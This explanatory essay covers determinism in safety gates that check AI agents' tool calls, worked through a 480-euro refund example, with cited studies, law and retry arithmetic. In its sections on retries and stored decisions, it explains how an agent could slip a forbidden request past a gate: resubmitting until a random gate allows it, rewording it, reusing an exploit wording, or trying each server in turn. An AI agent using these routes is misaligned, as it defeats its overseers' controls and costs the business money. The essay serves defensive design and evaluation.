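# Determinism and reproducibility in safety gates for AI agents

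## Safety gates and what determinism means for them

A safety gate checks the actions of an AI agent, a language model that acts by calling software functions. When the agent proposes an action, such as a payment, the gate decides whether to allow it, deny it, or escalate it to a human before it goes ahead. A gate is deterministic if it always returns the same decision for the same request in the same circumstances. Determinism is rarely in question for ordinary software, since a function that checks whether 480 is less than 500 always gives the same answer. But some developers now put a language model inside the gate, and a language model can give different answers to the same question.

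Most writing on determinism in gates is recent. Much of it is in preprints from 2026, some of them by people who build or sell the gates they describe. The concepts are older. Metrologists, who study measurement, long ago distinguished several kinds of agreement between repeated results, and in the late 2000s computer security researchers developed a general theory of properties that no single run of a program can violate.

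### Agents, tool calls and gates

Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who works on controls for agents, describes an agent in *Agent Safety is a Box* as something that runs models and tools in a loop towards some goal. The model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which names a function and gives the values to pass to it. For example, a call to a refund function might give an order number, an amount and a reason. Ordinary software then reads the call and runs the function. A gate sits between reading the call and running the function.

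Brooker wants the check to sit outside the agent and limit only its tool calls, because limiting what the model may think would work against the flexibility and inventiveness people build agents for. If the outer layer caps each refund at the purchase price and permits one refund per order, a shop can work out the most it could lose on refunds without knowing what text an attacker has slipped into the agent's input.

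The agent must also have no way to bypass the check, because a deterministic check is of little use if the agent can reach the payment function without it. On Amazon's platform, the agent's runtime environment blocks all of its network traffic except to the gateway that holds the policy. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists the prevention of bypass separately from determinism. It also requires a decision for every valid input, a signed log entry for each decision, and denial whenever the agent's credentials are invalid or the policy is unavailable, which engineers call failing closed.

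Papers differ on what a gate may return. *Before the Tool Call* uses the three decisions above. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) adds "modify", attaches obligations (conditions that go along with the action) to a decision, and uses "approve" to mean that somebody still has to approve the action, which is easy to misread. These differences matter little for determinism as long as everything with consequences counts as part of the decision. For example, an allow that obliges the shop to notify its fraud team is a different decision from a plain allow.

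### Written rules, learned models and mixtures

The simplest gate is a list of written rules. Amazon's AgentCore Policy, for example, uses rules written in a policy language called Cedar. Brooker gives one that permits a call to a refund function if the caller's username is "refund-agent" and the amount is below 500. TechTarget's *How governance as code controls AI agent risk* describes the same arrangement with Open Policy Agent, a rule engine whose language is Rego. The engine evaluates each request at the tool-calling layer and can send high-impact ones to a person.

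Gates based on written rules can also use database records. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) studies gates that look up the relevant database entry before a call that would change it, for instance to check whether an airline reservation is eligible for cancellation. These gates only read the database and call no model. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a test suite for tool-using agents, they recovered what the study calls a meaningful portion of the cases in which the agent had silently left the database in a wrong state.

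Other gates rely on a learned model, usually because nobody can write down all the hazards in advance. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, built gates for robots under the control of general-purpose models; in one of their trials such a robot carried a cup of milk over a power strip, which is bad for reasons that a list of forbidden commands would miss. Before each action a second model looks at the camera images and the proposed action and returns a safety score $s$ between 0 and 1. The gate compares the score with a fixed threshold $\tau$:

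$$d = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & \text{if } s > \tau \\ \text{reject} & \text{if } s \le \tau \end{cases}$$

A rejected action goes back to the planning model, which has to propose something else. A learned gate can also return a verdict instead of a number. Zhu and colleagues mention the coding agent Codex, which passes proposed actions to a separate reviewer agent.

A mixed gate combines the two. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), a policy is a function that takes the agent, its steps so far, its intended action and some shared records, and returns the probability that the action would break the policy. The paper requires this function to be deterministic but still allows a model to act as judge. The call to the judge becomes another step in the agent's history, and the function reads the judge's answer there along with its other inputs. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) describe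 a related design for software development in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*. A coding model may work in any way inside a bounded region, and a check with conditions fixed beforehand decides whether the result can leave the region.

It matters more when developers use a model than whether they use one at all. Amazon's AgentCore Policy lets people write policies in plain language and converts them into rules. If a model makes a mistake in the conversion, the rule is wrong in the same way for every request. Mandl and colleagues describe this as the limiting case of their scheme, in which all variation ends before the system starts to run.

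### A refund of 480 euros

Suppose an online shop uses an agent for customer service. A customer writes that a coffee machine arrived with a cracked water tank, and the agent proposes a refund of 480 euros. The gate has two written rules. The refund must be under 500 euros, and the customer must have had fewer than three refunds this month. This customer has had two.

If either rule fails, the gate returns deny. If both hold, it asks a language model whether the stated reason is plausible. If the answer is yes, the gate returns allow. If the answer is no, it returns escalate so that a human at the shop looks at the claim.

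Both rules hold here and will hold on every check as long as the count stays at two. Any difference between two runs can come only from one word of the model's answer.

### The definition

Write the gate as a function:

$$d = G(a, P, S)$$

Here $d$ is the decision. The action $a$ is the proposed tool call after normalisation, which rewrites it into a standard form so that two spellings of the same request become identical. The policy $P$ consists of the two rules with their numbers and the instructions to the model. $S$ is everything else that may affect the decision, such as the refund count, the date and the model version. The formula separates $P$ from $S$ because people change a policy on purpose, while much of $S$ changes by itself. Outside the formula, "system state" means $P$ and $S$ together.

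The gate is deterministic if, for any two runs $i$ and $j$,

$$a_i = a_j,\; P_i = P_j,\; S_i = S_j \;\Longrightarrow\; d_i = d_j$$

*Faramesh*, a preprint by Fatmi (2026), uses the same three arguments. Fatmi works for the company that makes the gate of that name. The preprint includes a short trace in which an agent tries to send an email. Under version 12 of the policy and a given state, the gate returns "defer", meaning that the email must wait for human approval. The gate returns "defer" again when it evaluates the same email with nothing changed, but it returns "deny" with a tighter policy or a different state.

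A deterministic gate can approve a request and later deny an identical one, because the definition doesn't require the same decision for different values of $S$. Once the shop has paid the 480 euros, $S$ has changed. The customer's count now stands at three, so the gate denies an identical second request, even though it approved the first an hour earlier.

The definition therefore depends on what $S$ includes, and papers differ on this. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* passes the current system state to its policy function but promises determinism only "for a fixed input and policy version", which is exact only if "input" includes that state. *Before the Tool Call* has no separate argument for state; its function takes the tool call with its context, the agent's credentials and the policy. A count of past refunds would have to be included in one of those, or the promise of determinism would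 fail for the shop's second rule.

$S$ can also include too much, a problem that *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) raises for language models in general. A server often processes one user's prompt together with other people's, and the other prompts can change the result. If the whole group of prompts counts as the input, the server may well be deterministic, but each user still sees answers vary for no visible reason. If $S$ includes enough, almost any computer program is deterministic, but the claim is empty because the same state never recurs. To make a useful claim, one has to list the contents of $S$ before the test, and the list has to be short enough for the same state to recur.

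For a mixed gate it helps to write the model's answer as a separate quantity $m$:

$$d = H(a, P, S, m)$$

The fixed part, $H$, is deterministic in its four arguments. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* requires only this when it moves the judge's answer into the agent's history, so it attributes any variation between runs to the agent and none to the policy. That is a fair way to account for the variation, but the shop has bought the judge and the fixed function as one gate, $G$. If the judge finds the cracked tank plausible on Monday and implausible on Tuesday, with $a$, $P$ and $S$ all unchanged, $G$ is not deterministic even though $H$ has worked correctly.

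The same formula shows when variation in the model does not affect the decision. For a refund of 520 euros, the amount rule fails, so $H$ returns deny whatever $m$ is. A mixed gate is deterministic on every request that the written rules decide on their own, so its developers can reduce the set of requests exposed to model variation by writing more rules, without changing the model.

To make gates deterministic, *Before the Tool Call* bans model inference from the evaluation path. This removes a large source of variation, but it is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for determinism. A gate made of written rules can still read a clock or a counter that nobody has declared as part of $S$. Conversely, *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that a model on a local machine repeated its outputs exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed. Hosted models came with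 no such assurance, even at the setting that is supposed to remove randomness.

### Properties that people confuse with determinism

The terms repeatability and reproducibility come from laboratory measurement. The 2012 edition of the International Organization of Legal Metrology's (OIML) standard vocabulary of measurement defines both by the conditions under which a measurement is repeated. Under repeatability conditions, the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and place stay the same, and the measurements are repeated within a short time. Under reproducibility conditions, the places, operators and measuring systems differ. Sending the coffee-machine refund to one server fifty times in a minute therefore measures the gate's repeatability, while comparing a server in Dublin today with one in Frankfurt next week measures its reproducibility.

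Repeatability and reproducibility are matters of degree. In metrology, they are kinds of precision, usually expressed as a number. A gate is deterministic only if it always returns the same verdict for the same input, so one that does this in 99.9% of runs has excellent repeatability but is not deterministic.

Whether determinism implies reproducibility again depends on $S$. If the state includes the processor type, results in Dublin and Frankfurt can differ indefinitely and still meet the definition. Fatmi tested repeatability, and 10,000 repetitions on a single Apple workstation gave the same hash (a short fingerprint of some data). His text connects this result to the standard form of the request, so it seems to concern normalisation more than decisions.

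Computer scientists have a competing usage, based on who repeats the work. In *Artifact Review and Badging*, from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), repeatability means that researchers can repeat their own computation, reproducibility means that an independent group can get the same result with the original researchers' materials, and replicability means that an independent group can get it with its own materials. ACM previously used the last two terms the other way round. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* announced the swap, which applied to the badges ACM awarded to papers after 15 May 2020, so the date of an older paper helps show which definitions it uses.

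Determinism does not make a gate correct. The measurement vocabulary distinguishes accuracy, which is closeness to the true value, from precision, which is closeness of results to each other, and warns that people confuse the two. A gate that denies everything is deterministic and repeatable, and its decisions don't change with the machine or the wording of the request. But it is wrong about the cracked water tank and every other honest claim, and tests that only check whether its decisions stay the same cannot detect this.

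If each request in each state has exactly one right decision, a gate that is always right must also be deterministic. Often, though, more than one decision is acceptable. For example, the shop may accept either allowing the 480 euros or asking a human first, so a gate could vary between the two without making a mistake. Mandl and colleagues acknowledge that several results may satisfy the conditions of their exit check, and that another run may produce another of them.

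Robustness to rewording concerns how a gate treats different inputs with the same meaning. "The tank was cracked" and "the water container had a crack in it" are two values of $a$ unless normalisation merges them, and determinism doesn't require any relation between their decisions. A gate that searches the reason for the word "cracked" is deterministic, but it will always treat a customer who writes "split" differently. Joshi and colleagues similarly found that language models that looked fully reliable on one standard wording of a prompt failed at a substantial rate once the researchers paraphrased or reordered it.

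Replay recomputes a recorded decision from its stored input and state, and it is possible without determinism. *Causal Agent Replay* records every input that could vary, including the model's answer, so that the surrounding software can run again from the record. For the refund, this means storing the model's "plausible" and feeding it back into $H$. The replay correctly returns allow, but it doesn't show what the model would answer if asked again.

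Suppose the shop's gate sends one refund in twenty, chosen at random, to a human as a spot check. For each request, the gate draws a new seed (the number that starts a random sequence) and logs it. An auditor can use the logged seeds to recompute every past decision exactly. Two live runs of the same refund in the same state can still produce different decisions, because each draws its own seed.

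Including the seed in $S$ makes the gate deterministic only in a trivial sense, since a seed drawn afresh for every run practically never recurs. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) has a better way to keep random sampling. It derives the seed from a hash of the state, so that the same action in the same state under the same contract yields the same random samples. A shop that chose its spot checks this way would still check about one refund in twenty, and would pick the same ones on every run.

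A deterministic gate can still be impossible to replay. For example, a decision by the two written rules on their own cannot be replayed if nobody stored the refund count when the decision was made. According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, an auditor can reproduce a result only if they know the shared records as they stood at evaluation time. Making a gate deterministic does not preserve those records.

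Some authors prefer a weaker aim than determinism, called distributional reproducibility, in which single answers may vary but their frequencies stay stable. Joshi and colleagues, who use this term, argue that the aim suits language models better, since a model defines a probability distribution over answers and a single fixed answer hides it. A gate that allows the coffee-machine refund in nine runs out of ten, this week and next, would meet that standard, although the customer in the tenth run would have reason to object. *Insuring Every Action* rejects distributional reproducibility for a more technical reason. The study collects each agent's proposals once and runs them through many contracts to compare the outcomes, and any remaining randomness would distort every comparison.

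### Same decision, same reason, same steps

Two runs of a gate can match in their decision, in the reason given for it, and in the steps that led to it. Joshi and colleagues borrow terms for the first and third kinds of match from research on large-scale scientific computing. External determinism means that the final results are identical, and internal determinism means that every step of the execution is identical.

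*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) measured the consistency of financial agents separately at three levels. For each case, it compared the recorded decision across runs, then the set of tools called, then the order of the calls, including repetitions. The decision measure can overstate consistency. When the software could not find a valid decision in the model's text, it filled in a default, "investigate" for compliance cases, and the records do not show which decisions are defaults. A model that produced unreadable text every time would have scored as perfectly consistent. Results from fail-closed gates can be misread in the same way, since fifty denials in a row may mean that a gate applied its rule fifty times or that it crashed fifty times.

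A gate needs to return the same decision, including any obligations, every time it receives the same input. Mandl and colleagues call two results equivalent if they agree in the properties that later processing uses. For a gate, those are the properties that determine what happens to the money. A learned gate may return a score of 0.83 on one run and 0.79 on the next, but with a threshold of 0.5 both scores mean allow, and nothing downstream changes. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* requires its policy function to return the identical probability each time, which is stricter than necessary for enforcement alone.

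A reason code that a gate returns to an agent should count as part of the gate's output and be as stable as the decision. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* return a structured reason with every rejection, and an agent may well use it to choose its next move. For example, a refund of 520 euros to a customer who has already had three this month might break both a limit on the amount and a limit on the number of refunds. The gate will deny it in any order, but if it reports only the first failure, it will return "amount too high" or "too many refunds" depending on which check finishes first. An agent that reads "amount too high" may try again with 490. A free-text explanation kept on file can vary in wording without much harm.

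Identical internal steps are useful mainly for debugging the gate. The shop's gate may look up the count before or after the amount, and the order doesn't matter to anyone outside as long as it affects neither the decision nor the reason code.

### Why it takes two runs

Most safety rules apply to one run at a time. For example, a single payment of 600 euros violates the rule "Never pay out 500 euros or more". Determinism, however, is defined by comparing run $i$ with run $j$. A single run can only be compared with itself, which it always matches, so whatever the gate returned for the coffee machine, that one decision is consistent with determinism.

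Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, supply the general theory. They call the record of one execution a trace and describe a system by the set of all traces it could produce. An ordinary property sorts traces into permitted and forbidden ones. A hyperproperty sorts whole sets of traces, which makes it possible to express demands that relate one run to another. For a gate with the set of possible runs $T$, determinism reads

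$$\forall\, t, t' \in T:\quad \mathrm{in}(t) = \mathrm{in}(t') \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{out}(t) = \mathrm{out}(t')$$

where $\mathrm{in}(t)$ stands for the triple $(a, P, S)$ and $\mathrm{out}(t)$ for the decision.

Within this theory, a safety property is one whose violation shows up in finite time and can never be undone. If every violation can be shown with at most $k$ traces, Clarkson and Schneider call the property $k$-safety. Their example for $k = 2$ is observational determinism, a confidentiality requirement that a system look deterministic to a user who sees only public data. A violation is a pair of runs that start out alike for that user and then visibly differ. For the gate, the declared triple takes the place of the public data, and undeclared details, such as how busy the server is, take the place of the secrets. Those details do not affect a deterministic gate's decisions.

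The security version that Clarkson and Schneider use does not count an early stop as a violation. That exception does not carry over to a fail-closed gate, because the gate turns a stop into a decision. If the model answers in time on one run and the refund goes through, but is slow on the next run and the gate escalates, the two runs together are a violation.

Two runs are enough to refute determinism if the gate makes different decisions with the same $a$, $P$ and $S$. No number of later agreements can undo the refutation for that version of the gate. However, records must show that the inputs were the same. If they reveal an undeclared difference, the gate's owner can add it to $S$ and make a weaker claim, or remove its influence and keep the original claim.

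No finite number of agreeing runs can prove that a gate is deterministic, because a later run could still conflict with one of them. A deterministic gate will show no conflicts in any subset of its runs, but testers only ever see a subset, and it can be free of conflicts even when the full set is not. For example, a gate that changes its decision once in ten thousand runs will usually pass a test of a hundred.

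A proof that the gate is deterministic has to come from how the gate is built. Clarkson and Schneider show that every $k$-safety property of a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of $k$ copies of it running side by side, so the standard methods for reasoning about single runs apply to the combined system. For the refund gate, we can trace two copies with equal $a$, $P$ and $S$ through the code. Both copies compare 480 with 500, then two past refunds with the limit of three, and take the same branch each time. Each copy then asks its model whether a cracked water tank is plausible. One receives $m$ and the other $m'$, and equal values of $a$, $P$ and $S$ do not guarantee that these answers are equal.

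## Why the same request should get the same decision

If the answers $m$ and $m'$ differ, one run of the gate pays the 480 euros at once and the other makes the customer wait for a human. Neither outcome is a disaster, and preventing the difference costs money. The main arguments for preventing it concern auditing past decisions, the value of tests, agents that retry after a refusal, and equal treatment of customers. These problems don't all need the same remedy. For example, a shop can largely solve the retry problem by keeping a record of its earlier decisions, without changing the model.

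### Recomputing a decision

Suppose the shop's accountant audits the 480-euro refund from last month and asks whether the policy called for it. The shop claims that a written policy governs its refunds, which is true only if each decision follows from the policy and the facts. The most direct way to check this is to apply the policy to the recorded facts again and compare the results. But the comparison is informative only if the policy and the facts determine the decision, and they do so only in a deterministic gate.

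If the gate is deterministic and the accountant's calculation returns deny where the log has allow, something has gone wrong. Perhaps somebody altered the log, the gate ran another version of the policy, or the record of the state is incomplete. If the gate includes a model whose answers vary, the mismatch may also come from that variation alone. A match is also weaker evidence that the log is accurate. Suppose the judge answered "implausible" and an employee later changed the entry to "allow". If the judge finds this claim plausible nine times out of ten, a rerun will usually match the altered entry.

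The obvious objection is that a good log is enough. If the gate records the request, the policy version, the refund count, the model's answer and the decision, the accountant can read what happened, replay the decision from the stored answer, and check that the rules correctly returned `allow`. Nobody expects a manager who approved a refund to make the same decision in a blind retest a month later, so it seems odd to demand that of a model.

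This objection is strong, but a log records the model's answer without the reason for it. The choice between allowing and escalating the refund depended entirely on $m$, which appears in the log as a single word. A deterministic judge would show that the answer depended on the claim and the state, and not on when the gate queried the model. This would help an auditor, though less than advocates of recomputation sometimes suggest, because repeating an answer does not explain it.

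### What the law requires

Lawmakers and regulators have so far asked for records and controls, not identical outputs. The European Union's AI Act places most of its technical duties on systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 12*, the Act's record-keeping provision as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system presents a risk or has changed substantially, and support monitoring once it is in use. For systems that check people against a biometric database, the logs must at least record details such as the start and end of each use and the input that led to a match. The article does not require that anyone be able to rerun a system and get the same output.

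The provision on accuracy and robustness, the European Commission's *Article 15*, comes closer. It requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of both and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The words "in those respects" tie consistency to the level of performance, not to individual decisions. A gate that wrongly allows 2% of forbidden requests every month would be consistent in this sense even if it allowed different ones each month. The article also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies", and a lawyer could try to count changing decisions among the inconsistencies. But this duty is a matter of degree, and the article's example of how to meet it is redundancy, such as a backup plan.

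Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved their start dates to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under the product laws in Annex I. Most systems on the market by then will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An online shop's refund gate would probably not count as high-risk. A gate made only of written rules may not be an AI system under the Act, because the Act's definition refers to systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs.

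American bank regulators replaced their guidance on model risk in April 2026, and the new text leaves out most of what a gate for AI agents would contain. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, counts deterministic rule-based software as a "model" only if it is based on statistical, economic or financial theory. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are novel and rapidly evolving. If a bank ran the refund gate, the guidance would not cover its two rules, which are deterministic and not based on such theory, or its language model, which is generative AI.

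A gate with a conventional statistical fraud score could still be covered. The guidance recommends that banks validate such models (normally before first use), compare their outputs with real outcomes, continue to monitor them and document them adequately. It refers to acceptable ranges of performance and does not require identical outputs. It also does not set enforceable standards, so a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it, although regulators may still act against unsafe practices. For tools the guidance excludes, banks work out suitable controls under their own risk management.

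### Relying on a test

Before the shop switches its gate on, it might test the gate on 200 invented claims for which staff have already marked the right decision. Suppose the gate gets them all right. That result is useful only to the extent that the gate behaves the same way in use as it did in the test. A deterministic gate will decide all 200 claims the same way again, provided the relevant state is the same. If the gate's decisions vary, the test sampled only one decision per claim, and the gate may get the same claim wrong the next morning.

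*Reason Less, Verify More* shows how misleading a single run can be, although its figures are for agents, not gates. The researchers ran a small model, gpt-4o-mini, five times on each of 50 airline tasks, at the setting meant to remove randomness. It succeeded in 29.6% of runs, but only 8.0% of tasks succeeded in all five. The two figures would have been equal if it had solved each task either always or never. Some of the variation may have come from the simulated customer, which was also a language model. Even so, a tester who ran each task once and approved those that succeeded would have approved many that failed on another run.

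One reply is that testers should run each request many times and report how often each decision occurs. Joshi and colleagues favour this approach and argue that single deterministic runs can be misleading. In their experiments, such runs underestimated the risk of rare but dangerous outputs, which appeared only when they drew many samples and varied the prompts.

Frequencies carry over to later use if they are stable, and for some purposes they are all the shop needs. For example, the shop can use them to estimate roughly how many claims a month will go to a human, but not to promise what will happen to a particular claim. Testers risk the underestimate that Joshi and colleagues describe when they examine only a model's most likely answer and the developers then deploy the model with random sampling, because the deployed system is different from the one they tested. If the gate is deterministic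 in both testing and deployment, it gives only one answer to the same input, though the warning about varied prompts still applies.

Determinism also makes it easier to test changes. Suppose the shop raises its limit from 500 to 600 euros, repeats the 200 claims in the same state and finds that three decisions have changed. If the gate is deterministic, the new limit caused all three changes. Otherwise, some of the decisions might have changed anyway, and the shop would have to run the old version several times to find out how many. Joshi and colleagues agree that bitwise determinism, in which outputs are identical down to the last bit, is extremely valuable for debugging and for checking that an update has broken nothing, but they object to making it the default aim.

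### Asking again after a refusal

The argument about retries depends on three assumptions: an agent can resubmit a refused request with little effort, each submission gets a new chance of approval, and a single approval is enough. The third clearly holds for payments, since money that has left the account is hard to get back.

Suppose every forbidden request has a probability of 0.05 of passing on each try, independently of earlier tries. The probability that the gate refuses it 20 times in a row is $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36. The probability that at least one try succeeds is therefore

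$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

A deterministic gate might always allow a fixed 5% of forbidden requests and always refuse the rest. An agent with one forbidden request then has a 5% chance of getting it through. Trying 20 times doesn't raise that chance, because the gate makes the same decision each time.

| Tries of the same request | Fresh 5% chance on each try | Fixed 5% of requests always pass |
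|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 5% |

A test that submits each request once would give both gates the same error rate.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this effect the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The paper measures it on an image classifier whose defence adds random noise to several copies of a picture and takes a majority vote on their labels. As the number of attempts grew, the share of pictures labelled correctly on every attempt fell when the noise was new each time, but stayed level when the same noise was reused. The version with new noise did worse in all the comparisons, even with the 100 copies per vote that the defence's inventors had used.

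If $p$ is the probability that the random version handles an input correctly, the probability that it does so $N$ times in a row is $p^N$, which is never larger than $p$. The comparison with a fixed version holds on average over many inputs. On any one input, the fixed version is either always right or always wrong, and where it is wrong, a random version may still be right.

Agents retry refused requests even when no one has told them to attack the gate. In one airline task in *Reason Less, Verify More*, the agent kept getting the same refusal, never found a plan that the policy allowed, and failed in all five runs. The repetition did no harm because the gate always gave the same answer. If the gate had wrongly allowed forbidden requests 5% of the time, one of the retries might eventually have got through.

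The 64% figure is a worst case because it assumes that every forbidden request has the same chance of passing. A model may block most of them every time and let a few through only on some tries. Suppose that one forbidden request in ten passes half the time and the other nine never pass. The average chance of passing on the first try is again 5%, but 20 tries raise it only to about 10%, because almost every request that can pass has done so by then. For any gate with a first-try average of 5% and independent tries, the average chance of passing at least once in 20 tries is between 5% and 64%, depending on how much the chance varies across requests.

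A more serious objection is that an agent can reword a request instead of repeating it, and a deterministic gate may decide differently on the new wording. If each wording independently has a 5% chance of being one the gate allows, an agent that tries 20 wordings has a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

Joshi and colleagues add that determinism makes an exploit reliably repeatable once someone has found it. If an agent finds wording that gets a forbidden refund approved, it may be able to reuse that wording on order after order, whereas a random gate would approve only about one in twenty such requests. The shop can reproduce the fault just as reliably and confirm that a new rule fixes it. Until the shop notices the fault, though, it may lose much more money than it would with a random gate, especially if it seldom reads its logs.

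### Storing the first decision

A gate can keep retries from getting a fresh chance even if its model isn't deterministic. When a request first arrives, the gate runs the model and stores the decision under a fingerprint of the request, the policy and the relevant parts of the state. When the same fingerprint appears again, the gate returns the stored decision without running the model. Only the first try counts, so the 64% chance falls back to 5%.

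All copies of the gate must share one store of past decisions, or an agent could try each server in turn. If two identical requests arrive at the same moment, two copies may each query the model. Each copy must therefore save its decision before returning it, and the first one saved must apply to both requests. The fingerprint must leave out details such as the exact second, or no request would match an earlier one. But it must include everything that should change the decision: if it left out the refund count, the stored "allow" for the coffee machine could authorise a second payment of 480 euros.

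The main drawback is that mistakes persist. If the model first judges wrongly in favour of a forbidden request, the gate allows every repetition until somebody deletes the entry or changes the policy. A mistaken refusal lasts just as long. In the refund gate, an answer of "implausible" sends the claim to a human, who can correct a mistake, but a gate that denied such claims outright would need some form of appeal.

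A limit on attempts is cruder but easier to build. If a written rule blocks an order after three refused refund requests, an agent with an independent 5% chance of approval on each try succeeds with probability $1 - 0.95^3$, or about 14%. That is worse than 5%, but a per-order count also includes reworded requests, which the store of past decisions treats as new.

Stored decisions help little with audits or tests. An accountant can look up a stored answer but cannot derive it again. A claim that the gate allowed in testing may get a different first answer in live use, unless the shop copies the stored decisions to the live system. Two copies of the gate that start with no stored decisions can disagree about the same claim, so storing decisions does not make the gate deterministic in the sense defined above.

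### Equal treatment and lotteries

Two customers buy the same coffee machine at the same price, find the same crack in the tank and have the same refund history. The gate approves one refund immediately and holds the other for three days until a human reviews it. A difference in treatment should be justified by a relevant difference between the cases. There is none here, so any explanation the shop gave the second customer would apply equally to the first.

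Someone could object that a lottery also treats people equally. If a clinic has one dose of a drug and two equally ill patients, tossing a coin gives each the same chance, and most people would accept that as fair. A gate that allows every such claim with 90% probability also gives every customer the same chance.

But the clinic tosses a coin because it cannot treat both patients, while the shop can easily pay both customers. Chance is also useful in spot checks, where people should not know in advance whom the shop will examine. There, someone chooses the odds and can show that the draw followed them. Nobody chose the judge's 90%, or established that it is the same for customers who write fluently and those who don't. If the shop wants to examine some claims at random, it can run a proper draw.

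Determinism ensures less equality than this argument may suggest. The two customers have different names and order numbers, so their requests are different inputs, and a deterministic gate can still treat them differently for arbitrary reasons. For example, it could escalate every order number ending in 7. Equal treatment is a stronger requirement, because the decision must depend only on things that matter. Determinism removes only one source of arbitrary differences. A store of first decisions doesn't remove even that source for these two customers, because their requests have different fingerprints.

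### The case for variation

An older security argument favours randomness. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) points out that spammers guess which features a filter relies on and then alter them, and proposes adding randomness both when training a model and when using it. In experiments on spam and network intrusion data, this made a standard method more robust, even though the method already had some randomness.

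Lucas and colleagues examined whether randomness was what made random defences for image classifiers work. They fixed the random seed in three published defences and compared the fixed and random versions under attack. For the defence based on voting, the two versions reached the same accuracy at about five copies per vote. For another, which cleans a picture before classifying it, the results were nearly identical.

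The third defence, which cleans pictures with a diffusion model (a model trained to remove noise from images), did lose accuracy. It classified 88% of the pictures correctly in its random form and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised this to 83%, and rotating through three matched the original. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection came from the cleaning and not from the randomness. The figures support that, although fixing the seed to a single pattern still reduced accuracy. A rotating defence is deterministic only if its place in the rotation counts as part of the declared state.

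The same researchers argue that randomness makes a defence harder to study. If an attack on a randomised defence fails, the defence may be sound, or the randomness may have disrupted the test. Some randomised defences looked strong at first but failed once researchers took the randomness into account. With a deterministic defence, evaluators can search systematically for inputs it handles wrongly and reproduce any errors they find.

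This evidence comes from small images rather than payment requests, so it applies to gates only by analogy. Most of it also concerns attackers who know the defence's internal workings. Lucas and colleagues cite earlier work in which randomness helped against attackers who could only send queries and observe the results. An agent outside a gate is usually in that position. A gate's owner can keep some of this benefit by deriving the random draw from the request and a secret key. Outsiders then cannot predict the draw, but the same request always gets the same one.

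Joshi and colleagues make a broader case against determinism. They argue that a single fixed answer hides a model's uncertainty. They also report that methods that combine several sampled lines of reasoning perform worse when a deterministic system reduces those lines to one.

If the judge is split 51 to 49 over the cracked water tank, the claim should probably go to a human, but a single answer of "plausible" doesn't show the split. The gate can instead run the judge fifteen times, using the same fifteen seeds for every claim, and send the claim to a human unless at least twelve answers agree. The fifteen answers may differ from each other, but the final decision will repeat as long as the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt and seed. This takes fifteen model calls per claim instead of one.

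Much of their criticism is aimed at a stricter property than gates need. They distinguish bitwise determinism from "semantic stability", in which the meaning or the outcome stays the same while the wording may change, and a gate needs something closer to semantic stability. Joshi and colleagues raise a fair objection about speed, noting that systems that force a model to repeat its output exactly still run noticeably slower, even after recent improvements.

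### How much written rules can do

Written rules avoid that cost because they call no model. But rules simple enough to be deterministic may be too simple to prevent much harm. *Reason Less, Verify More* (July 2026) provides evidence for and against this objection. In its airline environment, the tools carry out any well-formed command, even one that the airline's policy forbids. Without gates, 78% of the agent's failures left the database wrong with no error message.

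The researchers added four gates. One blocked cancellations that the fare, timing, insurance or flown segments ruled out. The others blocked wrong baggage updates, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records the agent had not yet read. Over 250 runs, the agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second set of 750 runs with different seeds gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks that succeeded in all five runs rose from 8.0% to 26.0%.

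Most of the gain came from tasks in which a gate refused a request. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the change on the other tasks was small enough to be due to chance. In one task, the simulated customer gave false information to obtain a cancellation. The gated agents solved it in all 16 attempts, compared with at most one in 16 without gates, because the gate checked the database instead of relying on the customer's claims.

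The cancellation rule was responsible for nearly all of this, and it was the only rule whose removal lowered the success rate. The researchers compared the refused commands with the correct solution to each task and found that all 161 of the cancellation rule's refusals were right. Only 2 of the baggage rule's 42 refusals were right, although it was just as deterministic.

The gain also disappeared outside the airline tasks. In the retail tasks, the tools already refused forbidden commands, so the gates had little to add. Success on eight tasks fell from 40 to 37 of 64 runs, largely because a coding error in a gate blocked corrected commands that the shop's tool would have accepted. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a test of how well models call software functions, the gate refused nothing in 200 cases, and success was 52.5% without it and 51.0% with it.

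The study has other limits. A stronger model, gpt-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same four gates, but the researchers ran that experiment only once, and newer models may break the policy less often. They wrote and tested the rules on the same tasks, and they did not check whether firmer instructions to the agent would have worked as well. If a gate crashed, it let the command through. That may suit a benchmark, but a shop would want a crashed gate to block a payment.

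Still, the cancellation rule is a good counterexample to the claim that deterministic checks are trivial, because it combines several conditions, reads live data and prevents a serious mistake. Such a rule works only when the command and the database contain all the information needed to decide. The researchers acknowledge that policies requiring interpretation or human judgement need more than a deterministic check.

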